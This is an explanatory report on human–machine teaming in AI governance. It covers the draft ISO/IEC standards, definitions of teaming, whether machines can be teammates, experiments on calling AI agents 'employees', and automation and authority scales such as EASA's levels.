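# Human–machine teaming in AI governance: how standards define roles, accountability and oversight

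## What human–machine teaming means and which standards use the term

Human–machine teaming (HMT) is an approach to designing and governing AI that treats a person and a machine that share a task as one unit. Each has a defined role, and everyone involved knows who is accountable for the result. Researchers have studied such teams mostly in aviation, healthcare and defence. International standards bodies took up the idea in the early 2020s, and their main documents on it are still drafts.

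Maruyama (2022), in *Use cases and AI application guidelines in international standardization*, called a system for inspecting wind turbine blades "a good example of human-machine teaming". Fumihiro Maruyama led the working group on AI use cases at the time in SC 42, the joint committee on artificial intelligence of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A blade can be 75 metres long, and a hidden flaw, such as a wrinkle in the material, can be catastrophic once the blade is in service. One manufacturer therefore scans its blades with ultrasound, but a skilled inspector needs up to six hours to read one scan. Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, built the system, which converts the ultrasound data into colour images and uses an image-recognition network to flag suspicious regions. The inspector then examines only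 those regions.

According to Maruyama, the network reports more than 95% of defects and flags less than 20% of the blade. He says this cuts reading time by 80% and lets one inspector handle four or five blades a day instead of one. He gives no source for these numbers, and the saving of "almost 32,000" hours in his slides cannot be right. Reading 5,000 blades a year at six hours each takes 30,000 hours, so an 80% cut would save at most 24,000.

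He calls the arrangement a team because the network is not fully reliable and cannot explain its output. The inspector is meant to make up for both faults by checking what the network flags and explaining the verdict "on behalf of the team". The inspector can reject false alarms, but is not asked to check unflagged regions, where any missed defects would be. With coverage just above 95%, nearly one defect in twenty could leave the factory this way, and the inspector could not explain why the network missed it. If a blade with such a defect later breaks, the blame could fall on the inspector, on the manufacturer who told inspectors to skip unflagged regions, or on Fujitsu, depending on how they divided the work beforehand.

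### A broad definition and a narrow one

SC 42 is writing a general standard on the subject, numbered 25589. The public scope statement of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for human-machine teaming* (2025) describes HMT as the "integration of human interaction with machine intelligence capabilities" to solve problems and complete tasks.

Researchers define HMT more strictly. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define it as at least one human and one machine working together toward a shared goal. Interaction becomes teamwork only when two further conditions hold to some degree: the activities and outcomes of the person and the machine depend on each other (interdependence), and the machine acts independently and takes initiative (machine agency). Team members usually also have explicit roles, such as supervisor,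 performer or supporter. Verhagen and colleagues say they endorse no single definition, so theirs is best read as a summary of how the research field uses the term.

An ordinary spam filter shows how much the two wordings differ. Taken literally, the ISO/IEC phrase covers the filter and its user. The filter has a machine-intelligence capability because it classifies messages. The user interacts with it by occasionally retrieving misfiled messages from the junk folder, and together they complete the task of keeping the inbox usable.

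The research definition excludes a spam filter with fixed settings. The user depends on the filter, but the filter works the same way whether or not the user ever opens the junk folder. It also shows no initiative. Although it moves mail without being asked, it never prompts the user about a doubtful message or warns that it has started to misfile a certain sender's mail. A filter that learns from each correction is harder to classify, because its later performance depends on what the user does, and Verhagen and colleagues require only "a degree" of interdependence.

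The blade system is also a hard case. The inspector and the network share a goal, and the inspector's work depends on the network's flags, but the network's agency is doubtful because it only processes each batch of scan data it receives and returns a marked image. On a strict reading, SC 42's own showcase example is a careful user with a good tool rather than a team. The researchers' examples have the same problem. The table in which Verhagen and colleagues compare HMT with related concepts gives robot teleoperation as its example of teaming, but a robot that a person steers from a distance may have very little agency of its own.

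For governance purposes, a definition of human–machine teaming should require interdependence. When a person's work and a machine's work depend on each other, it becomes hard to say whose act produced an outcome, whether or not the machine takes initiative. A workable definition is therefore at least one person and one machine working interdependently toward a shared goal. This includes the blade inspectors and their network but excludes the fixed spam filter.

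The breadth of the ISO/IEC phrase is useful to a committee that wants one vocabulary for all dealings between people and AI. But a rule that makes sense for a rescue robot, such as a plan for who takes over when the robot fails, is wasted effort for a spam filter, so a standard that covers both has to distinguish between them later in the text. The scope statement is only a sentence or two long, and the definitions inside the draft, which is not public, may well be narrower.

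*When humans and agents form a collective* (Di Berardino, 2026) takes a narrower view still, covering only lasting teams in organisations, in which people and AI systems work together over repeated cycles and what the team did earlier can affect what the machine contributes later. The article presents a theoretical framework and reports no experiment. Its central rule is that a property engineers build into the machine does not by itself establish anything about the team. For example, a vendor may give an assistant a model of its user's habits, but only observing the two at work can show whether they then coordinate any better. For a standard, this means that inspecting the product alone cannot show that a team functions.

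### Neighbouring terms

Three other terms often appear in place of "human–machine teaming": human–machine interaction, hybrid intelligence and human-centred AI. Human–machine interaction is the broadest. It covers any contact between a person and a machine, however simple, including contact without a goal, such as idly chatting with a chatbot. The other two terms, like teaming, describe specific kinds of interaction.

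Hybrid intelligence combines human and artificial intelligence so that together they do better than either alone. Human-centred AI uses AI methods to extend what people can do while keeping them in control. Verhagen and colleagues distinguish both from human–machine teaming by asking what gets augmented, whose goals the work serves and what kind of work it is.

| Term | What it augments | Whose goals | Kind of work | Example |
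|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–machine teaming | Capabilities of person and machine | Shared | Mental and physical | Robot teleoperation |
| Hybrid intelligence | Intelligence of person and machine | The person's, the machine's or shared | Mainly mental | Data annotation |
| Human-centred AI | Capabilities of the person | The person's | Mental and physical | Augmented reality |

The categories overlap. A person and an AI system that pool their judgement to identify an object are both a hybrid intelligence and a team, and Verhagen and colleagues count such pairs as a subset of HMT. A firefighter who wears an augmented-reality helmet, by contrast, is using human-centred AI, because the helmet only extends what the firefighter can perceive.

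Human control is part of the definition of human-centred AI but not of HMT. A team needs a shared goal and mutual dependence, but a machine can still be the supervisor. Verhagen and colleagues list machine leadership among the subjects that researchers have so far neglected. Calling a system a "human–machine team" therefore doesn't guarantee that the person is in charge, and designers or lawmakers have to provide for human control separately.

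### Where the idea came from

The idea has roots in human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers found that a machine seldom takes over one task and leaves the rest of the job unchanged. An autopilot changes what the pilot has to watch, just as the blade network changes where the inspector looks. The belief that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else is called the substitution fallacy. It is still discussed, for example under the heading "past and present" in Denno's *Human+AI Teaming Standards Roadmapping Panel*, a set of slides for a May 2026 discussion among engineers and standards writers. If a machine can't simply replace a person, engineers have to design the work that people and machines do together, and "team" is a natural word for that group.

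Armed forces then did much to spread the term. The UK Ministry of Defence published Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*, in 2018. In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported on human–AI teaming in 2022 and listed 57 research goals. The US Navy wanted a more focused set, and a workshop of 23 experts produced five priorities.

*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency's technology programme, explains why armed forces are interested in teaming. Armies want large numbers of cheap robotic systems because modern war destroys equipment so quickly; Ukraine was reportedly losing more than 10,000 drones a month. They want these systems to be more autonomous because radio links fail in combat and one soldier cannot steer many machines at once without being overloaded. Yet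 commanders have little reason to field weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict, and there is still strong ethical pressure to keep people involved in the use of deadly force. Teaming is meant to allow machines more autonomy while keeping people involved. Rickli and colleagues are wary of this claim. They report confusion and hype around the term, and in his preface Ladetto asks whether "team" is the right word when one member is a machine, a dispute that has its own literature.

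The ISO/IEC work, by contrast, has its background in Society 5.0, the Japanese government's long-term vision of a society that joins digital and physical systems to benefit its members. Japanese experts in SC 42 have been the main promoters of the work. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) held the *International Symposium on AI Standards* (2024) on behalf of the economy ministry. The symposium's programme states that Japan proposed HMT to ISO/IEC to put the relationship between humans and AI in order "in a unified manner".

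In the same programme, AIST argues that standards bodies used to bring order to an industry after its products had reached the market, as they did with digital television, but that countries now develop AI standards, policy and technology together to encourage public acceptance. That helps to explain why a standard on HMT is under way even though, as Verhagen and colleagues complain, researchers have not yet agreed on the requirements for good experiments in the field. The committee may settle the vocabulary early enough to be useful, but it may also standardise distinctions that later evidence does not support.

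### How a standard comes about and what force it has

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. According to the foreword to its standards, every national body interested in a subject has the right to a seat on the committee that deals with it. ISO/IEC numbers the stages of a project from 00, preliminary work, through proposal (10), preparation (20), committee draft (30), enquiry (40) and approval (50) to publication (60). According to *ISO文書作成工程* ("ISO document preparation process"), a chart by the Japanese aerospace industry association SJAC, a proposal needs two-thirds in favour and experts from at least four countries. At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft needs two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. After publication, ISO reviews the standard every five years. The standard is voluntary but becomes binding when a contract requires it or a law refers to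 it. The European Union also uses harmonised standards, which have a softer legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, for a standard that supports a given law, and if it accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity, but they can still prove compliance in another way. An ISO/IEC standard has this effect in Europe only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

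### The three ISO/IEC projects

SC 42 has three projects with human–machine teaming in the title. None has been published, so none can yet support a contract clause or a presumption of conformity. The projects' titles and stages are public, as are the scope statements for two of them, but the drafts are not.

The oldest is TR 42109, *Use cases of human-machine teaming*. "TR" stands for technical report, which informs and sets no requirements. In December 2023 *International standards portfolio to enable AI applications*, a presentation by the committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, still listed number 42109 as a preliminary item called just "Human-machine teaming". *Use cases of human-machine teaming* (2024), a page by the German standards institute DIN, gives 6 May 2024 as the start of the narrower project. In April 2026 DIN listed the document as a committee draft. The working group gathers use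 cases first and derives requirements from them afterwards. The blade inspection came from an earlier collection of use cases, on AI in general. According to AIST, one of the editors of TR 42109 is Barbara Ritah Atim of the Uganda National Bureau of Standards, so the work is no longer purely Japanese.

ISO/IEC 25589, *Framework for human-machine teaming*, is planned as a full international standard. ISO/IEC opened the vote on the proposal on 11 November 2024 and registered the project on 1 April 2025. By July 2026 it had become a committee draft, according to DIN's page *Framework for human-machine teaming* (2025), and public listings show no later step. Publication before 2027 is unlikely because the draft must still go through an enquiry vote, which takes twelve weeks. The programme of AIST's *International Symposium on AI Standards 2025* (2025) lists Yuchang Cheng as the editor. He is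 a research manager at Fujitsu, which built the blade system.

According to its scope, the framework will supply concepts, terms and definitions for the relationships between people and machines, a set of technical characteristics, and design principles. It will also give guidance based on ISO/IEC 5339, an existing standard on AI applications, which sorts parties by whether they make a system, use it or are affected by it. Maruyama applied this standard to the blade case, where Fujitsu is the producer, developer and provider, the blade manufacturer is the customer, the inspectors are the users, and people who live near the turbines are among those affected. This classification does not settle how the inspector and the network should divide the scan between them, which a framework for teaming would have to address.

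A slide in Denno's set from the May 2026 panel gives one public hint about the framework's approach. According to the slide, the framework has five types of relationship, which "cover all the patterns with humans and machines in symmetry", but the slide does not list them. If "symmetry" means that a machine may hold any position that a person may hold, including supervisor, then the framework will describe teams without specifying who should be in charge. That would leave the question to other documents, such as ISO/IEC 42105 and the European draft standard on human oversight, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 on how control passes between machine and person.

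The newest project is ISO/IEC 25880, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* (2026). ISO/IEC opened the vote on the proposal on 26 January 2026 and lists 21 April as the closing date, which fits the usual twelve-week voting period. The project was registered on 17 June, and ISO's page still shows it at that stage.

Despite its early stage, 25880 could have the most practical effect of the three. It is scoped to include requirements as well as guidance, and in ISO usage an organisation must meet the requirements to claim conformity. Auditors can check requirements, and contracts can cite them. The scope also covers everyone who develops, produces or uses AI applications, which in the blade case would include both Fujitsu and the manufacturer. It concerns AI systems "in practical operation", where instructions such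 as "skip the unflagged regions" take effect.

The people who would have to apply such requirements have not settled what they should specify. At a workshop on AI in manufacturing that NIST (2026), the US standards institute, held in Maryland, Denno asked panellists whether standards for human–machine teaming should prescribe processes, such as how a team carries out an inspection, or artefacts, such as a scheduling system with teaming functions built in. He also raised a problem that any audit would face. Engineers traditionally validate a system when they deploy it, but a human–machine team keeps adapting, so six months later it is no longer the team they validated. NIST has since made human–machine teaming one of five threads in its research programme *Super Intelligence (SI) for Manufacturing*.

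## Whether a machine can be a teammate

Ladetto's doubt about the word "team", in the study by Rickli and colleagues, belongs to a dispute that researchers have carried on for some twenty years. The case for the word runs as follows:

1. Teamwork requires a shared goal, interdependence, mutual predictability and the repair of misunderstandings.
2. Some machines can meet these conditions well enough.
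3. People should design and govern whatever meets these conditions as a team member.
4. Therefore, people should design and govern some machines as team members.

Some critics say that the list of conditions is too short, and others say that machines fail to meet it. A third group says that even a machine that met the conditions would be better designed as a tool.

### What teamwork requires

The conditions come from research on how people work together. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) identifies four requirements for "joint activity", which it defines as an extended set of actions by people who coordinate with each other.

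The participants must agree to work together, which Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact. This agreement is often unspoken and commits everyone to align their goals to some degree and to correct mistaken beliefs when they notice them. The goals need not be identical. Relay runners share one goal, while drivers on a highway each want to get home safely and rely on the others to follow the rules of the road. Anyone who drops out must give notice, as a driver does by switching on the hazard lights while rushing someone to hospital.

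Participants must also be able to predict one another's actions, because nobody can plan their part of an interdependent task without knowing roughly what the others will do. They must be able to redirect one another when conditions change. They also need common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let them understand each other's messages. Common ground takes work to maintain. During an Army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw a brigade commander call a staff member just to check that the person had noticed a change on the shared display, because the display could not show who had seen it.

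None of these requirements concerns status, which Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) consider essential in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaboration assumes the parties are, or at least behave like, similar kinds of agent, with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. AI systems are not agents of this kind. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it reaches a goal, but at least one human always chooses the goal, a relationship they call heteronomy. That human's interests may also differ from those of the person working with the machine. Employers will probably own the AI in most workplaces, so Evans and colleagues describe it as an extension of capital, not labour.

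Teamwork probably does not require similar status. Klein and colleagues expected that machines might one day join teams in the way a young child or a novice can, and a child is not a full moral agent either. The point about goals is harder to answer. Human employees also pursue goals that an employer chose, but they have interests of their own and can object, bargain or resign. Staff who are told that they share a goal with an AI system can reasonably ask whose goal it is.

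### Whether machines meet the conditions

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass of Stanford University wrote in 2007 that "robots fail as teammates," a line that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes with approval in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*. Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them. They added that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to treat it like a human teammate, and that people react badly when it falls short.

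Klein and colleagues require a team member to have mental models, because it has to keep track of what the others intend and whether they are in trouble. They too were pessimistic about machines doing this, and wrote in 2004 that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other. They turned their requirements, which do not include a sense of self, into ten challenges for engineers.

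*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a company's invoices, as an example of what businesses now call an "AI employee". The agent has a job title and its own inbox or chat thread. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a memo listing any discrepancies, and recommends that the manager approve, reject or hold the payment. It can request missing documents and schedule payments, but a human manager has to sign off before any money leaves the company. The ratings below are based on that description, not on a trial of the agent.

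| Challenge | What the machine must do | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the joint goal and its role; give notice if it cannot continue | Partly: it has a role, but no stated way to report its own failure |
| 2. Adequate models | Track what teammates intend and whether they are struggling | Not shown |
| 3. Predictability | Act predictably and predict others | Partly: it follows a routine, but does not predict the manager |
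| 4. Directability | Let people change its behaviour as conditions change | Largely: the company sets its powers and a manager approves payments |
| 5. Status and intentions | Make its state and next steps obvious | Partly: it recommends an action, but does not say how sure it is |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Read signals from teammates | Partly: it receives messages, but may miss anything unwritten |
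| 7. Goal negotiation | Discuss and revise goals | Not shown |
| 8. Collaboration | Plan jointly, and replan as work proceeds | Not shown |
| 9. Attention management | Point people to what matters without flooding them | Partly: the memo lists discrepancies |
| 10. Cost control | Keep the effort of coordination low | Partly: one packet holds everything for an approval |

The agent comes closest to meeting the challenge of directability, mostly because people set rules for it. Klein and colleagues recommended such rules, which they call policies, because people can tighten them without rewriting code. The gaps mostly concern the person the agent works with. Nothing in the description suggests that the agent could tell an attentive manager from one who approves everything without reading it.

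Verhagen and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that machines in general still lack the knowledge, skills and strategies to manage interdependence with people effectively. Agents built on language models may do better than the table suggests at reading messages and discussing goals, since they can handle ordinary language. But it's hard to say how much better, because researchers have no agreed test. They have used most simulated environments for human–machine teams only once or twice.

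Progress on one challenge can also make another harder. Klein and colleagues warned that a machine that adapts to its operator may become less predictable, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. The claim that machines meet the conditions "well enough" is therefore plausible for narrow jobs in which a person makes up for what the machine lacks, but not yet for the kind of teamwork people manage with each other.

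### Whether to design machines as team members

Shneiderman would object to modeling machines on human teammates even if the machines were better. He thinks engineers who do this copy human abilities and neglect what computers do best, such as searching huge databases or sensing things people cannot. One team designed a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing what its camera picked up, although the video would have given them more detail and reached them faster.

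Shneiderman prefers "tele-bots", devices that combine a lot of automation with human control. His examples include the Da Vinci surgical robot, which lets surgeons make precise movements inside small body cavities. Its manufacturer stresses that the surgeon performs the surgery. Shneiderman also argues that computers are never responsible, legally or morally, and that names should reflect this. He notes that the US Air Force began calling its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" to make clear who is responsible for them. He doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, but he objects to designers doing so.

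Supporters of teaming can agree with most of this. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) sets two basic requirements for a machine: users must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. A surgeon at a Da Vinci console needs both. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, makes interdependence central to designing robots that work more like teammates. In this sense, "team" names a design method in which engineers work out what the person and the machine need from each other, without having to give the machine any moral status. Verhagen and colleagues cite team designs that reserve moral decisions for people and leave only the others to machines.

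Researchers still disagree about how much the machine should do to stay coordinated with the person. Klein and colleagues want it to model the person, direct the person's attention and negotiate over goals. Shneiderman would rather give the person a very good display. He admires the Bloomberg terminal, on which financial traders arrange many windows of data side by side and draw their own conclusions. A display like this may be enough for a trader but not for a pilot. According to Klein and colleagues, the most highly automated flight-management systems often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

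### A calculator, a search dog and an agent that works alone

A calculator is a tool on either view. It is extremely predictable, and its user can redirect it at once. But it works the same way whatever the user does with the answer, and it cannot detect when the user has typed the wrong number. Predictability alone doesn't make a machine a teammate. If anything, it is a strength of simple tools. Klein and colleagues observe that people quickly entrust tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms and are more reluctant to trust complex agents.

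A search dog is a harder case for the critics. The dog and its handler depend on each other because the handler cannot smell a person under rubble and the dog cannot call in a digging crew. Training teaches each to understand the other's signals. If the handler doubts an alert, the dog can search the spot again, which is a simple way to repair a misunderstanding. It seems natural to call the pair a team, although nobody would hold the dog morally responsible for a missed victim. If that use of the word is correct, teammates do not need similar moral status, and a team can include a member that bears no moral responsibility.

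The dog is only a partial precedent for machines. It probably doesn't know that the goal is to save someone, and works for a toy or for praise, but it does want the toy. It also gets tired and bored, which a good handler has to take into account. Evans, Robbins and Bryson could reply that the dog has goals of its own, whereas people choose all of a machine's goals.

Neither view fits well when an AI agent works alone for hours. Suppose an engineer asks an agent in the morning to write and test some software, and the agent returns the result in the afternoon. The two have a common goal, but for most of the day neither predicts, redirects or corrects the other. This is more like hiring a contractor. Fortune (2026) describes research in which people often approached AI agents through one of five mental models: tool, intern, service provider, teammate or expert. "Service provider" seems to fit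 this example best.

Calling the agent a tool isn't quite right either. According to Fortune, the user of a tool operates it, evaluates its output and remains responsible for the result, but this arrangement becomes insufficient as an agent gains autonomy. An engineer who spends ten minutes reviewing a day's work has not operated the agent in any ordinary sense. Shneiderman could point to the Mars rovers, which he counts as advanced automation under human control even though they move partly on their own, hundreds of millions of miles away. But the rovers have dozens of operators, and a company that buys an agent to save labour is unlikely to hire that many people to watch it.

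The team view is more useful here as a guide to design than as a description. Klein and colleagues say that a machine should signal when it is in trouble or near its limits, but warn that fixed alarm thresholds typically produce warnings too early or too late. A designer could instead split the job into stages and have the agent report after each one what it did, what it assumed and what it plans to do next, so the engineer can change the plan. This would make the agent more of a teammate, but it would also work alone for less time.

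### Whether the word affects accountability and trust

Engineers use the term "team" among themselves, but it matters to regulators because companies also use it with their staff. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (2026) distinguishes cues that invite people to see a machine as human, such as language and role framing, from the human qualities people then attribute to it. "Teammate" is such a cue, whatever the designer meant by it, and only experiments can show how it affects the people who hear it.

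Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing "teammate" against "tool", although their label was "AI employee". They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said that their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five job descriptions or budgets containing planted errors. All the managers were given the same drafts, but some were told that an AI tool had produced them, others that a human employee had, and others that an AI employee had. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), names the AI employee ALEX-3 and describes it as supervised by the manager.

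Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on a chart:

| Outcome | Change when the label was "AI employee" instead of "AI tool" |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | 7 percentage points lower (about 16%) |
| Requests for additional review | 22 percentage points higher (about 44%) |
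| Accountability assigned to the manager | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | About 8 percentage points higher |

These numbers are less certain than they look. When the researchers registered the study, they expected about 790 managers in the final analysis. If 23% of them had AI on a chart, only about 60 managers in that group saw each label. Organisations with AI on a chart also tend to be larger, and their managers use and like AI more, so something other than the chart may explain why the label mattered there. Wiles and colleagues mark the paper as preliminary. The consulting firm BCG, whose research institute took part in the study, summarised it in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which reports an 18% fall in errors caught but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

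The results don't show that the label raised trust in the machine. More trust in ALEX-3 should lead managers to check less and ask for fewer second opinions, but these managers caught fewer errors and asked for more second opinions. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that a person who drafts an email with ChatGPT will probably read it before sending it, because their name is at the bottom. Managers given an AI employee, Wiles says, tend to assume that their organisation would not have given them a bad one. That would be trust in the employer, and it explains the missed errors better than the extra requests for second opinions, which look more like passing the job to someone else.

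Managers also treated the AI employee differently from a human one. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, they checked work most carefully when they thought a person had done it. The survey also found a correlation, though not evidence of cause, between how leaders described AI and how managers felt about it. Where leaders used employee-like terms, managers were more optimistic about adopting AI, but they had less trust in how it would be used and worried more about their jobs.

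Other experiments found that working with an AI can increase the responsibility people assign to the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies that compare mixed teams with all-human ones. In one study, which had 602 participants and used a scenario about processing bank loans, participants rated the human's responsibility for high harm at about 66 out of 100 in the mixed team and about 51 in the all-human team. These findings don't contradict the shift in accountability that Wiles and colleagues reported, because their comparison was between two labels for an AI, not between an AI partner and a human one. People may hold someone more responsible when their partner is an AI, and that person may still feel less accountable once the company calls the AI an employee. Neither set of experiments directly compared the words "teammate" and "tool".

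A company can't discipline software as it would a person. One manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong, staff ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. But a bad performance review or a lost bonus would mean nothing to Kevin. Wiles and colleagues call this mismatch between who seems responsible and who can bear responsibility an "accountability wedge". They suggest that organisations pair each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and set review standards so that managers can't ask someone else to check the work instead of checking it themselves. ISO/IEC 25880, the planned standard on human–machine teaming in organisations, could require both, whether a company calls its agents teammates or tools.

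## How roles are divided between people and machines

Even when a named person answers for an AI agent's work, someone must still decide which tasks that person does and which the agent does. Engineers call this decision function allocation. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues approached it by listing what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as reacting fast and repeating a routine without tiring.

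Such lists work when each part of a job can be assigned entirely to a person or a machine. In most teams, though, both can do part of the same task, or each needs something from the other. Engineers have since described the division by how much the machine does, whose decision takes effect, or what each party needs from the other.

Maruyama's example of wind-turbine-blade inspection is a good test for all of these methods because it is simple and has a gap. Nobody has the task of examining the regions that Fujitsu's network leaves unmarked.

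### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of undersea robots that people control from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In slightly simplified form, its ten levels are:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
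| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects that |
| 10 | Selects and does everything, and ignores the person |

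The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person agrees. From level 6 on, the computer's choice takes effect unless a person stops it, and above level 6 the person may not learn of the choice in time to stop it.

The blade system operates at two different levels on this scale, so an average would misrepresent it. When the network marks a region as a possible defect, an inspector decides whether it is one, which is roughly level 4. Unmarked regions pass, and an inspector would find out more about them only by going to look, which is closer to level 8.

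Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens solved part of this problem by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. In the blade factory, the scanner acquires the data, the network analyses it, the inspector decides whether a region is defective, and other staff act on the verdict. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, a research review by Begum and Aqlan (2025), reports that Parasuraman and other colleagues later advised designers of military command systems to have machines do most of the acquiring and analysing, but to automate decisions only moderately. In simulations, a framework that followed this advice improved operators' performance and awareness of the situation.

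On paper, the blade system follows the advice too. But inspectors are told to skip unmarked regions, so the network's analysis becomes a decision for most of the blade. The software would be identical if inspectors read every region and used the marks only as hints. A buyer therefore cannot tell the level of automation from the product alone, because it depends partly on how staff are told to use the output.

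SC 42 sets out its own automation scale in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The scale runs from no automation through assistance, partial, conditional, high and full automation to autonomy. Under the standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. All other systems are heteronomous, a term Evans, Robbins and Bryson also use. A car that could drive anywhere without help would be fully automated, but it would not be autonomous unless it could also give itself a new purpose.

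Other organisations use "autonomy" much more loosely. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU-funded aviation project, applies the term to any agent that can select, start and control its own behaviour. *Autonomy*, from the US research institute Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses it as the name of an entire scale of human–machine teaming, with six steps from "manual" to "machine only". The bottom step is a script whose outcome the operator fully knows and controls. A contract for an "autonomous" system should therefore specify which definition applies.

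Maruyama classifies the blade system as "partial automation", which in ISO/IEC 22989 means that some sub-functions run fully automatically while an outside party controls the system as a whole. The label fits, but it doesn't specify which sub-functions run without a person. In the blade system, one of these is passing four-fifths of a blade as sound.

Standards writers keep producing scales of automation because scales are short and easy to compare. The most familiar, from ISO/SAE (2021), has six levels of driving automation. ISO (2025) defines levels for earth-moving machinery but sets no requirements for the machines.

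A scale can also revive the substitution fallacy, because moving up one level looks as if a machine takes over one step and the rest of the job stays the same. The SafeTeam Consortium traces the wish to replace people partly to statistics that attribute 60 to 90 percent of major accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to "human error". Those statistics leave out accidents that people prevented, as when a crew landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Designers who overlook such contributions may remove them unintentionally. An inspector who read a whole scan could also notice an unfamiliar kind of flaw, even if the job description didn't mention it. Under the new division, the inspector sees less than a fifth of the blade, although Maruyama lists changes in defects over time as a threat to the blade system.

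### Categories of authority

Aviation has a scheme that puts authority first. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, classifies AI systems by whose decisions take effect and how far a person can still step in. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, has three main levels:

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the end user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The end user, with support from the AI | The end user | Everything; the AI only supports |
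| 2, human–AI teaming | The end user, or the AI under the user's direction | The end user or the AI | Oversee everything and override it at any time |
| 3A, advanced automation | The AI | The AI | Monitor from a distance and safeguard |
| 3B, advanced automation | The AI | The AI | Nothing during the operation |

EASA's levels are more useful to an investigator than a measure of how much the machine does, because each level includes a position on who is accountable for the result. EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice, so the end user remains accountable even when the AI selects and carries out an action. For Level 3, EASA says only that the transfer of authority will need special consideration.

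Level 2 has two parts, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the AI helps the user reach the user's own goal. In collaboration, the two pursue a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and communicate about it. Issue 02 also distinguishes them by whether the division of tasks can change. Designers fix it in advance for a cooperating system, while a collaborating system and its user can change it as they go.

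Suppose a storm closes the airport where an aircraft was due to land. With a 2A system, the pilot asks for alternatives, picks one, and tells the system to load the new route. A 2B system would already be tracking fuel and weather along with the pilot. It might propose to work out the diversion while the pilot talks to air traffic control, and take over the radio frequencies if the pilot became overloaded.

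EASA has changed its name for Level 2, all of which it called "human-AI teaming" in 2024. In the summary it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) calls the level "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" and includes a Level 0 for systems that analyse information in the background without interacting with a user. The latest full text, Proposed Issue 03, appeared on 3 June 2026. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, the document now reserves "teaming" for collaboration. If so, EASA has moved away from the broad ISO/IEC phrase and towards the researchers' definition, which requires a shared goal. The same assistant could then count as part of a team under ISO/IEC documents but not under EASA's.

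A certifier has no obvious way to establish that a pilot and a machine share a goal. People choose the machine's goals, as Evans, Robbins and Bryson stress, and a 2A system that plans a fuel-saving route is in practice working towards the same end as the pilot. The division of tasks is easier to check, because a certifier can test whether it changes during a flight and whether the pilot knows who is doing what after each change.

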